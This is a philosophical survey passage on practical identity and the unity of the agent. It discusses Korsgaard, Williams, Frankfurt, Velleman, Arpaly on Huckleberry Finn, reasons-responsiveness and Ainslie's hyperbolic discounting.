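Brown objects to the argument itself, because he thinks people can rationally value being a parent or a soldier without valuing their rational agency. A mother may value being a mother because she loves her children, not because she needs some identity or other. Korsgaard can reply that this need accounts for only part of a role's importance, but it is doubtful that it accounts for any. People need a language to say anything, but that need doesn't make what they say more worth saying. Brown also argues that someone could accept the conclusion and still put their duties as a soldier or a friend above their duties to humanity.

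Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, reviews three further critics. Andrea Sangiovanni thinks Korsgaard confuses an account of what valuing involves with a reason for thinking something valuable, and so never explains why rationality is valuable. Paul Guyer argues that nobody can derive an objective value from a commitment. If people must value rational agency because they can't otherwise be agents, they can still ask why they should care about being agents. Korsgaard must then either keep answering such questions forever or treat the value of agency as basic. Rae Langton holds that things can be valuable as means even if nobody exists to value them. If she is right, human choice isn't the source of all value.

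Guyer's question resembles the shmagent's, and Korsgaard could answer it as Ferrero did, by saying that anyone who asks it is already an agent. But that reply doesn't answer Sangiovanni's objection. The fact that someone can't help worrying doesn't show that worrying is valuable, and the same may be true of choosing. Erkan thinks a modified theory can avoid all three objections. It would make autonomy depend partly on a person's relations with others, and would explain why it is wrong to take decisions away from people for their own good.

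Even without these problems, the argument would only show that each person must value her own humanity. Korsgaard says that consistency can make me admit that your humanity matters to you, but can't make it matter to me. To close the gap, she adapts Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. According to that argument, a word that could refer only to a sensation nobody else could know about would have no meaning, because nothing would count as using it wrongly. A person can also fail to follow a reason, so Korsgaard infers that reasons can't be essentially private either. This may show that people must be able to explain their reasons to one another, but it doesn't obviously show that they must act on one another's reasons, since an egoist can explain his reasons too.

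### Cohen's Mafioso

Cohen's Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour that is vicious but gives him a firm practical identity. Cohen had heard that real members of the Mafia are less heroic, so he calls this one idealised. The Mafioso doesn't believe in relieving suffering or telling the truth for its own sake. When he has to do something hideous and is tempted to run away, he steels himself because he would otherwise risk losing his identity.

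He does everything Korsgaard's account of obligation requires. He steps back from his fear or pity, considers it as someone who values himself as a man of honour, and finds that he can't act on it. He also has integrity in her sense, since he lives up to his standards even when it is hard.

Korsgaard concedes that the Mafioso's obligation is real because, on her theory, endorsement creates obligations and he has endorsed this one. She thinks he ought to reflect further because the rule of reflection is to continue until one reaches an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. If he followed this rule, he would discover that he couldn't value his humanity and remain a Mafioso, so he has a deeper obligation to give up the role.

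The reply depends entirely on the step to humanity, and it leaves him obligated to do hideous things until he takes that step. It also reverses the expected relation between morality and unity. His commitments fit together until he reflects as far as Korsgaard wants, when he finds that the identity he has built his life around conflicts with one he can't give up. He might end up more unified, but only after losing much of the integrity he had.

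A less ambitious reply would appeal to the Mafioso's other roles. Brown discusses a similar reply by the French philosopher Vincent Descombes to an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's. In the example, some Nazis who are trapped and certain to die decide that it befits them to spend their last hour killing Jews. Descombes points out that real Nazis had other identities too. A university rector who makes research serve the party is mistaken about what a rector is for. Brown answers that the rector may know that he is a bad rector and care more about being a good Nazi. The Mafioso may likewise know that he is a bad neighbour.

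Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula shows that a person's aims can fit together and still be wicked. *Responsibility and the Unity of Self* (Graves 2020) makes the same point with a consistent deceiver. The Mafioso example shows that a person can also have integrity and still be wicked, at least if integrity only means being true to oneself.

### Keeping faith from love or from fear

Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams says that if the man looks for an impartial principle that permits him to save her, he has "one thought too many", and his wife might reasonably have hoped that he would just think of her. Korsgaard seems to explain the case better than traditional Kantians do. Being her husband is part of the man's practical identity, so he can save her because she is his wife.

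Moland thinks this only replaces one unwelcome thought with another. In the 1996 book, Korsgaard describes every obligation as "a reaction against a threat of a loss of identity". If so, the husband saves his wife to preserve his own identity, and she could object to that motive too. Moland says people usually keep their commitments because they want to, because it gives them joy, or out of habit.

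The sentence about loss of identity is certainly too strong. According to a blog post by Downing, Cohen objected that an act a person considers wrong may be typical of him. A man who is always late for his friends may think, as he apologises again, that this is just like him. He has broken an obligation without any threat to his identity. Downing suggests that by identity Korsgaard means a person's identity as a free and rational agent, while Cohen means his particular loyalties. But Korsgaard's account of ordinary obligations also depends on particular loyalties.

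The objection that the husband is thinking about his own integrity isn't fair to Korsgaard's best view. If he values himself as a husband, he already treats his wife's danger as a reason to act. When he sees her in the water, he needn't think about his identity at all, just as a native speaker needn't think about grammar. The risk to his integrity may explain why failing her would damage him so badly, but it needn't be his reason for jumping in. Korsgaard's talk of being worse than dead makes it easy to confuse the two, and she would do better to use it only to explain how a betrayal would harm him.

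The wife could still object to Korsgaard's claim that particular identities matter partly because people need them. Moland finds Frankfurt more reassuring, although Frankfurt also thinks that people need something to love. In his view, a person who loves nothing has nothing important to do, and this threatens the self. But people don't choose whom they love, and loving his wife can meet the husband's need only if he cares about her for her own sake, not for what he gains from it.

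Korsgaard could say much the same about identities. Being a husband gives a man reasons to live only if he cares about his wife and not just about having a role. She accepts that people don't choose all of their identities, so she needn't claim that he picked his wife as a way of unifying himself. But then his love explains much of why he has those reasons, and his need for an identity explains only why he would be lost without some identity of this kind.

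### Williams on projects and unity

Williams's account of integrity doesn't depend on a principle of choice. In 1973 he imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work and has a chance to join a laboratory that develops chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic man will take the job. A utilitarian would tell him to accept, since the research would then go more slowly and his family would be better off. Williams thought this requirement was an attack on George's integrity, because George would have to set aside the convictions he most deeply identified with whenever a utilitarian calculation favored doing so.

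Such convictions belong to the projects around which people build their lives. Williams thought that some desires depend on the assumption that one will be alive, as when someone wants a toothache treated. Others, which he called categorical desires, give a person a reason to go on living. His example of someone without them is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has lived for more than three hundred years thanks to an elixir. She has run out of things to want and is too bored to continue. Categorical desires arise and fade, and they needn't have anything to do with morality. Their dependence on time is central to *The Predicament of Temporality* (Bagnoli 2025), a chapter on Williams's dispute with Kant.

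They can also conflict with a person's obligations, or with what she wanted before. Anna Karenina has a husband and a son, and she falls in love with Vronsky. Williams held that she has to judge her life from her present perspective, so a past commitment can guide her only if it still connects with something she cares about. Bagnoli takes him to think that complete unity is impossible, because people have several sources of practical necessity and no common standard to rank them. On this reading, he also thinks complete unity is undesirable, because someone who ordered her whole life by such a standard might have to give up what made it worth living.

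Korsgaard would regard the doctor's conflict as a task, and hope that the doctor could reorganise her roles. Karenina could not resolve her conflict that way, because if she stays with her family, she loses what now gives her life meaning, and if she leaves, she fails people who still have a claim on her.

Bagnoli defends Kant by arguing that deliberation can not only arrange a person's existing desires but also produce a new incentive, respect for the moral law, which may move her against everything she currently wants. Williams's objection assumes that reasoning can't do this, so it begs the question against Kant. If Bagnoli is right, duty could move Karenina to stay. But Karenina might still be divided, and Bagnoli admits that recognising the obligation may be a heavy burden.

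As Bagnoli presents it, Williams's view also has a difficulty. She says that Karenina feels bound by forces pulling in different directions, but also that her obligations to her family no longer have any normative force for her. If they had none, leaving would be sad for her son but not a conflict for her. The example is tragic only because her son still gives her a reason to stay. It is therefore better support for the claim that some conflicts can't be resolved without loss than for the claim that morality is an outside constraint on people's projects.

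### Standing for something

Korsgaard and Williams both treat integrity mainly as a person's relation to herself. Cheshire Calhoun, in her 1995 essay *Standing for Something*, argues that it is also a social virtue. Everyone has to work out how to live with only her own judgement to go on, but that judgement can matter to others trying to answer the same questions. A person of integrity stands by her best judgement in front of them, without hiding it to avoid trouble or trading it for a reward. She also takes their disagreement seriously, since they are deliberating too.

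This lets Calhoun criticise the Mafioso without first proving that he must value his humanity. He stands by his code, but when he threatens people into silence, he isn't offering them a judgement about how to live, and he won't listen to theirs. He may be highly unified and still lack the virtue of integrity.

Calhoun also distinguishes integrity from wholeheartedness, Frankfurt's ideal in which a person is undivided about which of their desires to stand behind. Her example is María Lugones, a philosopher who described being both Latina and lesbian in communities that each had trouble accepting the other identity. Lugones could have become less divided by disowning one identity. Calhoun thinks she may have shown more integrity by remaining ambivalent, because she had judged, on reflection, that both were worth standing for.

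## Whether a divided person can act for reasons

Calhoun defended ambivalence against Frankfurt, who regarded it as a disease of the will. If Frankfurt is right, a person who endorses two incompatible desires has no settled will, so it is unclear whether she acts for a reason or the stronger desire simply moves her.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures that have desires. Animals want things, and some may even deliberate, but a person can also want to have a certain desire or to be rid of one. Frankfurt calls this a second-order desire, and a desire simply to do something a first-order desire. He calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will.

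Someone can have a second-order desire to feel a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, without ever wanting the craving to make him take it. Someone who wants to be moved to act by his desire to concentrate on his work has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Frankfurt thinks that only beings with second-order volitions are persons. A being that has desires but no second-order volitions is a wanton, though it may still be clever about getting what it wants. All animals and very young children are wantons in this sense, and adults sometimes act wantonly.

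Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts who have the same irresistible physical craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to move him. When he takes the drug he acts on a desire of his own, but he can still say that he takes it against his will, because he has sided with the desire to refrain. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he has no preference about which prevails, so he can neither win nor lose the struggle. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. His will isn't free, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But it also moves him because he wants it to, so Frankfurt says that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it.

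The woman with the job offer acted wantonly in case three, where the stronger desire simply moved her. Case two is harder to classify. Her policy there was to follow her strongest desire, so she seems to want whichever desire is strongest to be her will. In a footnote, Frankfurt mentions a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero, without knowing what that is. If the man's wish is a second-order volition, hers probably is too, which would make her a person by Frankfurt's standard even if she behaves much like a wanton.

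### Conflicting desires and a divided will

The unwilling addict's desires conflict, but he knows which one he wants to act on. He loses his freedom and perhaps his health, but he is still a person with a view about what should move him. Frankfurt thinks a conflict between first-order desires is harmless in this respect.

A conflict between second-order desires is more serious. Suppose an addict wants his craving to move him because the drug makes him good company, and also wants his aversion to move him because the drug is killing him. If he can't resolve this conflict, he has no preference about which desire should be his will. Frankfurt thinks a severe conflict of this kind "destroys him as a person". Either it paralyses him, or one of the desires moves him without his taking part.

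The addict could try to settle the matter by forming a third-order desire, but he might then need a fourth-order one to settle any conflict about that. Frankfurt answers that a person can end this regress by committing himself decisively. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work has decided that no further question about this remains. This is simpler than Korsgaard's answer to the regress that Garnett raised, since it doesn't require any principle of reasoning. But Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions on a whim, so a decisive commitment may have no good reason behind it.

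The willing addict fully endorses his craving, but he would take the drug however strong the reasons against it were. Being undivided about something is therefore not enough to make a person responsive to reasons about it. Being undivided might still be necessary, and Frankfurt's later work gives some grounds for thinking so.

In that work, Frankfurt reserved the word "ambivalence" for conflict between desires that a person identifies with. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* gives the example of a reluctant smoker who wants a cigarette but identifies only with her desire not to smoke. She isn't ambivalent, even if she goes on smoking. An ambivalent person identifies with both desires, so there is no single answer to what she really wants. A wholehearted person may still feel opposed desires, but she firmly sides with one. Frankfurt compared becoming wholehearted to the body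 healing itself, except that the rejected desire may survive, provided the person dissociates herself from it.

### The Rat Man

The last essay in the collection *Self to Self* (Velleman 2020) uses one of Freud's patients to challenge this medical comparison. The patient, known as the Rat Man, loved his father desperately and also hated him. He often thought of harm coming to his father but insisted that these were only trains of thought, not wishes. He turned some of his hostility on Freud and some on himself. He told Freud about a criminal act he remembered clearly but did not recognise as his own.

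Freud traced the Rat Man's illness to the patient's repression of his hatred. Velleman infers that the Rat Man fell ill because he tried to get rid of his ambivalence by treating one of his emotions as foreign, not because he was ambivalent. Frankfurt prescribes something close to this treatment, and had written of a rejected desire as "extruded entirely as an outlaw".

Velleman concedes that Frankfurt doesn't recommend repression. On Frankfurt's view, the Rat Man should have admitted that he hated his father and then consciously rejected the hatred. Velleman suspects that this would not have been much healthier than repression. He thinks people who are angry with someone they love usually do better if they let the anger mix with their other feelings and be changed by them. The Rat Man could have let this happen by accepting that he was ambivalent.

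Freud's interpretation of one patient is weak evidence for a general claim about mental health. Velleman says his moral doesn't depend on Freud's theory, because common sense supports it too. But common sense also supports taking sides in some cases. A father whose baby has screamed until four in the morning may feel a flash of rage. He can admit that the rage is his, and even talk about it the next day, while being wholly opposed to acting on it. It would not be healthier for him to remain undecided. A person can accept a feeling as his own and still refuse to let it become his will, and Frankfurt's 1971 account requires only the refusal. Velleman's objection is more damaging to Frankfurt's later description of rejected desires as outlaws, which suggests that the feeling must also cease to be part of the person.

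Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, defends Frankfurt roughly along these lines. He agrees that Frankfurt is unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression, but thinks critics who follow Velleman have not attacked the most compelling version of Frankfurt's view, which he finds in the earlier work.

Velleman also suggests that wholeheartedness appeals to people because they are afraid that their hostility might overwhelm their love, so they like to imagine that only the love is really them. He compares them to Jean-Paul Sartre's waiter, who plays at being nothing but a waiter so that he can forget that he is free to be something else. This could explain why people would believe in wholeheartedness even if it were a mistake, but it isn't evidence that wholeheartedness is a mistake. Velleman accepts that a conception of the self isn't wrong just because people wish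 it were true.

His own account of self-government requires less unity than Frankfurt's. He thinks a person acts autonomously when her understanding helps to motivate what she does. She can't regard her understanding as something foreign, because she has to use it to regard anything at all. An ambivalent person can therefore govern herself if her understanding of what she is doing helps to guide her.

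### Two loves that cannot both be served

Frankfurt admits that it is sometimes reasonable to be drawn in several directions at once, and denies only that ambivalence is desirable for its own sake. Feldman and Hazlett think that he still underestimates ambivalence, and they give the example of Sergio, who has been seeing David for a few months. The two men enjoy dancing, cooking and the same silly television programmes, but David groans whenever Sergio wants to analyse anything. Sergio wonders whether his attraction is superficial, and whether he is just a snob. Part of him wants to stay and part wants to leave.

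In one version of the story, Sergio would leave David if he were wholehearted, and he would be miserably lonely. Feldman and Hazlett conclude that he is better off ambivalent, and that such cases are common. But the benefit seems to come from the relationship. If Sergio could stay with David wholeheartedly, he would have the same company and fewer doubts.

Feldman and Hazlett have a better argument in a later chapter, *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, which concerns whether ambivalence is appropriate rather than whether it makes people happier. They argue that the same thing can be both good and bad, so inconsistent desires about it can be fitting, and that it can be reasonable to leave the inconsistency unresolved. David really is good company, and he really is impatient with something that Sergio values. If Sergio stopped caring about either fact, he would be less divided,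 but he would also be missing something good or bad about David. Coates similarly argues in *In Praise of Ambivalence* that people who are competent at recognising values are often ambivalent as a result, so ambivalence is regularly part of an agent's functioning well.

This argument is most persuasive when a person has two loves and can't serve both. Suppose a woman's father is seriously ill in Lisbon, and her husband, who is recovering from a breakdown, can't leave Toronto. Each needs her with him for the coming year. She loves them both, and she would think less of herself if either love weakened because it had become inconvenient. She may see her situation accurately. If she made herself wholehearted by deciding that her husband's need didn't matter, she would be wrong about his need.

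She still has to choose where to live. Suppose she goes to Lisbon because her father has less time left. If the doctors had given him ten years and her husband had been in danger, she would have stayed in Toronto. She recognises considerations on both sides and would act differently if they were different, so she is reason-responsive even though she still endorses both loves.

Frankfurt could reply that the woman isn't ambivalent, since she has decided which love should move her this year. That may be right by his 1971 standard, which requires only that she have a preference about her will. But if so, a person can have a settled will without being wholehearted in the stronger sense of having dissociated herself from whatever opposes it. In the terms used earlier, she has procedural unity without much substantive unity.

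A new job for her husband could remove the conflict between her two loves, but no change of circumstances could satisfy a man who wants both to spend his whole life in his village and to live abroad. *On essentially conflicting desires* argues that conflicts like his are quite common, and no worse for an agent than conflicts that are only a matter of bad luck. That seems right for someone who has to decide what to do this year. The villager can weigh his reasons for leaving as well as the woman can weigh hers, and the only difference is that he has less hope of avoiding the loss.

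A conflict of this kind also does not require a person to contain separate parts that do the wanting. Feldman and Hazlett think Plato was wrong to infer such parts from the case of Leontius. Leontius could want to look at the corpses and also want not to look. It would be contradictory to say that he both had and lacked the desire to look.

### Huckleberry Finn's lie

Unlike the woman in Lisbon, who acts as she thinks best, Huck in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* does the right thing while believing that it is wrong. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach what they hope is free territory, Jim talks about earning the money to buy his wife's freedom and then their children's. Huck is appalled, because he has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is theft, and Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never harmed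 him. He sets off in the canoe to report Jim, who doesn't know this and calls out that Huck is his only friend. Two armed men looking for runaways then stop Huck and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell the truth but can't, and says that Jim is white. He then lets them believe that there is smallpox on the raft, and they keep away.

Huck decides that he was too weak to do his duty and that a boy who starts badly has no chance of learning to do right.

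Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), described this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All of Huck's principles and arguments favor turning Jim in, and he has only a feeling against it. Nomy Arpaly disagreed in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She thinks that during their weeks together Huck has noticed many things that show Jim is a person like himself, although he has never explicitly drawn that conclusion. He hears Jim's hopes and fears, and he knows that they share jokes and superstitions. When he finds that he can't betray Jim, he is responding to what he has noticed. Arpaly concludes that he acts for good moral reasons and deserves credit for it, even though he would give the wrong answer if asked what he ought to do.

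The same argument applies outside morality. Arpaly also describes Emily, a student who believes that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily becomes restless and unhappy, finally leaves, and blames herself for being irrational. But her unhappiness is a response to many facts about herself and the programme that make it wrong for her. She has noticed these facts without putting them together. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts more rationally by leaving than she would by following her own judgement.

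On Frankfurt's theory, Huck resembles the unwilling addict, because at the moment of the lie he wants his sense of duty to move him, and a desire he regards as weakness moves him instead. But the addict's craving would move him whatever the reasons were, while Huck's reluctance seems to depend on who Jim is. He would probably have had no trouble telling the men about a stolen horse. If so, a person can respond to reasons through a desire he doesn't endorse, and being undivided isn't necessary for responding to reasons either.

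Someone who thinks that action requires unity can draw one reply from Korsgaard's own account. To act on a reason, in her sense, a person must be aware that his response is appropriate, and Huck believes that his is shameful. She could therefore grant that he is reason-responsive but deny that he acts on a reason. But then the best thing he does on the river is no more an action than the behaviour of the dog that waits at the kerb.

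It is more plausible that Huck lives by different principles from the ones he recites. Shortly before this scene he plays a cruel trick on Jim, sees how much it has hurt him, and apologises, although he has been taught that a white boy shouldn't humble himself to a slave. He has been treating Jim's feelings as reasons for some time. His principle of choice may therefore be something like loyalty to a friend, while the rule about property is only something he has heard all his life. On this reading, he is more unified as an agent than he realises.

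Arpaly could accept most of this description. But Korsgaard would have to give something up to use it, because she thinks a principle makes an act a person's own when he regards the principle as expressing himself, and Huck regards his loyalty as a defect. If loyalty is nevertheless his principle, then the way he actually treats people unifies him, not his view of himself. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had argued similarly in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999) that a person deserves more credit for a good act when the motives behind it are well integrated with the rest of her character. Unity then matters to praise, but it is a unity of motives that the person may know nothing about.

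A defender of unity can also point out how nearly Huck betrayed Jim. If Jim hadn't called out, or if the men had arrived a few minutes earlier, Huck might have told them. Afterwards he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and he resolves in future to do "whichever come handiest at the time". That policy is terrible for Jim, who could rely much more on someone who understood why not to betray a friend. This is a good argument for wanting one's judgement and concerns to agree, but it doesn't show that Huck had no reason for lying.

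Huck faces the choice again later in the novel, when he writes to Miss Watson to tell her where Jim is. He remembers their time on the raft and tears up the letter, accepting that he will go to hell for it. This time he chooses the act and sides with his loyalty, rather as the mother in Frankfurt's example sided with her desire to keep her child. Korsgaard and Frankfurt can both count this as his own act far more easily than the lie. So Arpaly's conclusion rests mainly on the earlier scene, and on a reading of it that Twain never quite confirms. That scene makes it believable that people sometimes respond to good reasons against their own principles, but it isn't evidence of how often they do so or how often they are merely squeamish.

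### What is it that responds to reasons?

Huck's concern for Jim responded to the reasons, but his judgement did not. Whether Huck himself responded to them may depend on whether reason-responsiveness belongs to whole agents or to the processes that produce their acts.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say that responsiveness to reasons belongs to the "mechanism", by which they mean only the way an act comes about. Their argument relies on a kind of example that Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose Jones is about to vote, and a man named Black has secretly put a device in his brain that will make him vote for Black's candidate if he shows any sign of voting against that candidate. Jones thinks it over and votes for the candidate on his own, and the device does nothing. He seems responsible for his vote. But he would have voted the same way whatever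 reasons he had been given, so it looks as if Jones himself is not responsive to reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza therefore examine the mechanism that actually led to the vote, which was ordinary deliberation. They hold it fixed and ask what it would have produced if the reasons had been different. They leave out the device because it is a different mechanism. They require the mechanism to recognise reasons in a regular, understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons. A man who counted a price of fifty pounds, but not sixty, as a reason not to buy a ticket would fail this test. The mechanism must also be able to produce a different act in response to a sufficient reason, but one possible situation in which it does so is enough. So a weak-willed person can pass even if he usually fails to act on the reasons he sees.

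Michael McKenna argues in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms* (2013) that agents, rather than their mechanisms, respond to reasons. This is closer to how people ordinarily speak. We say that a voter recognises that a candidate is dishonest, and it is at least odd to say that her deliberation recognises it. It is also hard to say where one mechanism ends and another begins, and Fischer and Ravizza have no general method for this and rely on intuition. In Huck's case, whether the mechanism was responsive to the reasons that mattered depends on how it is described. His concern for Jim was responsive to them, but his thinking about what he ought to do was not, and it didn't produce the lie anyway.

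Someone who agrees with McKenna still has to explain Jones. She can say that the device leaves Jones's abilities as they were and only stands ready to stop him from using them, so we should imagine him without it to find out whether he is responsive to reasons. That is reasonable, but it is very close to holding the mechanism fixed. The two accounts differ more about divided people than about Jones.

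Rovane's customs inspector, who keeps a smuggler's accounts at night, makes the difference clearer. By day he learns that a patrol will watch the coast road on Thursday, and he arranges his shifts accordingly. By night he plans a delivery along the same road that Thursday, because he never uses one job's information in the other. Each process of deliberation responds well to the considerations it takes in. If responsive mechanisms are enough, there is plenty of reason-responsiveness in this man, whether he is one agent, two, or neither. His deliberation needs enough internal order to respond in a regular pattern, but it doesn't need a common way of deciding or compatible ends.

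Fischer and Ravizza think a person is morally responsible for an act only if the mechanism that produced it is his own as well as responsive to reasons. He makes the mechanism his own, usually while growing up, by coming to see that his choices affect the world and that other people may fairly resent or thank him for them. This presupposes somebody who can take responsibility for the mechanism, so on their view unity is needed to own an act but not to respond to reasons.

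If McKenna is right, the inspector did not respond to his reason for avoiding the road on Thursday, however well each half of his life was organised. He knew the relevant fact and planned to use the road anyway. An agent as a whole is responsive to reasons only if what he notices in one part of his life can affect what he does in another. This is a form of procedural unity, and it comes in degrees, since most people keep some parts of their lives separate. It doesn't require substantive unity. The woman who went to Lisbon responded to her reasons as one agent, although her two loves still pull her in opposite directions.

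Huck fits this requirement better than the inspector does. The rule he had learned about property sent him off in the canoe, and what he had learned about Jim as a friend stopped him from answering the men. But he could not have stated or defended a way of ranking the two. If procedural unity requires a principle that a person accepts, as Korsgaard thinks, Huck lacked that unity when he lied. If a stable pattern of concern is enough, he had it, and a defender of McKenna's view can say that Huck himself, and not just something in him, responded to the reasons for protecting Jim.

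## Staying one agent over time

Motives can conflict even when a person never has them at the same time. The gambler gave his bank card to his brother on Monday, then on Friday he borrowed money to gamble, and he may have been undivided about what he wanted on each day. Before asking what makes him one agent on both days, it helps to know why his preference changed when nothing else had.

### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

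Most people would rather have a good thing today than next month. Economists call this discounting the future, and it doesn't by itself make anyone inconsistent. In exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its remaining value with each day of delay. Suppose that fraction is a tenth, and someone can choose between a reward of 50 on day 10 and a reward of 100 on day 13. The larger reward is worth nearly one and a half times as much to her as the smaller one whether she compares them on day 0 or on day 10, so her preference doesn't change.

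The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, argues that people and other animals don't discount like this when they choose spontaneously. He reports that a hyperbolic curve has repeatedly fitted experimental results better. On this curve,

V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of the reward, A its size, D its delay and k the rate at which the person discounts. Let k be 1 per day. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so she plans to wait for the larger one. By day 8 they are level at about 16.7. On day 10 the smaller reward is worth 50 and the larger only 25, and she takes the smaller one. She has learned nothing new about either. A rate of 1 per day is steep, but lower rates produce the same reversal with other amounts and delays.

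An older explanation of such lapses is that a cue, such as the sight of a dessert, triggers a sudden appetite that briefly raises the value of the worse option. Ainslie accepts that sudden appetites occur but doubts that they explain lapses in general. Almost every reward has some cue that regularly precedes it. A person who had often given in would learn to expect the appetite, and so would value the dessert highly all along. The explanation works only if the appetite keeps surprising her, yet addicts often foresee their lapses well enough to take precautions.

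### Bargaining with later selves

A review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* illustrates his theory with the writer John Cheever. In the morning Cheever plans to work that evening, but by the afternoon he prefers to drink, and the plan fails. He knows this about himself, so his problem each morning is how to get through the afternoon without drinking.

Ainslie describes such a person's condition as "limited warfare among successive motivational states". The preference that is strongest in the morning will have no effect unless it restrains the one that replaces it. A person can do this by external means, as the gambler did with his bank card. Other people take drugs that spoil their appetite, or hand their savings to a money manager.

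Willpower is supposed to work without such devices, and Ainslie explains it as a kind of bargain. In the afternoon, Cheever would most like to drink today and stay sober on every other day. But he will have the same preference tomorrow, and if he drinks today, he has less reason to believe he will ever stop. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by cheating while the others cooperate, but all do badly if everyone cheats. Once Cheever sees today's choice as a sign of what he will do later, drinking today also puts his sobriety on all the later evenings at risk.

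The curve shows why this might work. Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 comes up every week, and the person considers it on day 9, the day before the first smaller reward. If she considers only that week's choice, the smaller reward is worth 25 and the larger 20. If she treats the next four choices as one, the four smaller rewards are worth about 35.9 in total and the four larger ones about 37.4, so she prefers to wait every time. Grouping makes no difference to an exponential discounter, because the ratio between the values of the smaller and larger rewards is the same every week. But she has to group the choices early. If she waits until day 10, when she can have the 50 at once, she would have to group more than a year of weekly choices before waiting looked better.

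According to Ainslie, experiments have found that preferences reverse as rewards approach, that subjects choose in advance to commit themselves, and that they choose less impulsively when they decide about a whole series at once. These findings support the curve and the effect of grouping. They are weaker evidence for selves that bargain, since one person with unstable preferences who could predict her own behaviour might do the same things. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* instead describes a single patient, long-run self playing a game against a sequence of impulsive short-run selves. It cites brain scans suggesting that impulsive and planned behaviour involve different areas. The long-run self lasts throughout and tries to keep order. Ainslie's model has no such self, and what people call the ego emerges from the competition, as order emerges in a market that nobody runs. Preference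 reversals alone can't show which model is right.

Bargains of this kind also have drawbacks, which Ainslie calls compulsive side-effects. A man who believes that one glass of wine would ruin everything may be unable to drink a toast at his daughter's wedding, even if it would do him no harm. He stays consistent over time only by suppressing his desires, as Plato's money-lover does.

### One life to lead

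In her 1989 paper, Korsgaard considers a picture rather like Ainslie's, in which a succession of agents share one body and each needs the others' cooperation to have any kind of life. She then calls this way of putting it misleading, because asking why the present self should cooperate with later ones assumes that it already has reasons that don't depend on them.

Korsgaard thinks a person's present self usually has no reasons that are independent of her future. To choose at all, a person must identify with something that gives her reasons, and what people identify with tends to extend into the future. A student who spends the evening learning anatomy because she is going to be a doctor is pursuing her own aim rather than doing a favour for someone else, and she couldn't explain why she is studying without mentioning her future. Korsgaard therefore reverses the usual order of explanation: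 "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She adds that even the most trivial action takes a person some way into the future, so the idea of a merely present self has no clear content.

This last claim is true but proves little. Pouring a drink takes a minute and drinking it perhaps ten, so the self must last longer than an instant. But it could still last only an afternoon, and Ainslie's picture requires nothing longer. A connection that lasts for years depends on careers, friendships and other projects that take that long.

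In *The Politics of the Self*, Lenman (2009) imagines creatures without any such projects, which he calls Super-Anchorites. They eat plankton in a sea that is always full of it, and they never care what happened to them earlier or what will happen later. Lenman thinks they would be very strange but not irrational. Human beings depend much more on what they did before. Someone whose earlier selves had never studied, saved money or kept a friend would be badly off today and would care about it. So people have a strong need for unity over time, but this need comes from the kind of life they lead. Korsgaard could accept this, since she claims only that the need is practical.

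She does have to explain why a person should care about the whole of her future, because Parfit denied that reason requires it. He argued that a person can rationally care less about a future time if she will then have fewer psychological connections with her present self. This doesn't excuse the person who takes 50 on day 10, because, as Parfit points out, a person is hardly more closely connected with herself tomorrow than with herself next month, so three days can make almost no difference. His argument might apply to a boy who starts smoking knowing that he may suffer for it in fifty years. Parfit wouldn't necessarily call the boy irrational. But he compares future selves to future generations, who also have no vote, and he would say that the boy acts wrongly, just as if the boy had imposed the same risk on someone else.

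Korsgaard replies that facts about connectedness don't settle how much weight the boy should give the older man's interests. The boy must still decide whether to treat them as his own. But if he identifies with nothing that lasts beyond next summer, her argument gives him little reason to do so.

### Plans and policies

Michael Bratman explains unity over time without appealing, as Korsgaard does, to a universal law. He holds that an intention is usually part of a plan, and that a plan, unlike a desire, settles a question about what to do. Someone who decides on Monday to fly to Lisbon on Friday no longer considers whether to go, only how. She turns down a dinner at home on Friday evening and doesn't reconsider the trip unless something important changes. Her plan may leave out most of the details, which she fills in as Friday approaches. Her thinking on Monday thus guides what she does on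 Friday, when she understands her act as carrying out her earlier decision. Policies, such as not drinking on working days, do the same for recurring situations. Some policies concern which desires to count as reasons.

Bratman gives a special role to one of Parfit's psychological connections, the one between an intention and the act that carries it out, because a person who plans creates that connection on purpose.

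His theory better accounts for the woman with the job offer in the fourth case, who decides to stay with her friend on this occasion only. Korsgaard's argument excluded her as an agent, but carrying out her decision takes a month. She cooks, drives to the hospital and declines other invitations, and on most mornings she doesn't reconsider leaving. On some of those mornings she may want to leave more than she wants to stay. Her plan lasts the whole month and distinguishes her from whatever she happens to want that day, even though it doesn't commit her to do the same for other friends.

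Korsgaard might answer that the woman must at least have a general policy of keeping to her plans unless something important changes. Perhaps she must, but many people could have that policy without being committed to anything like morality, and she would be a single agent over the month because her commitment lasted.

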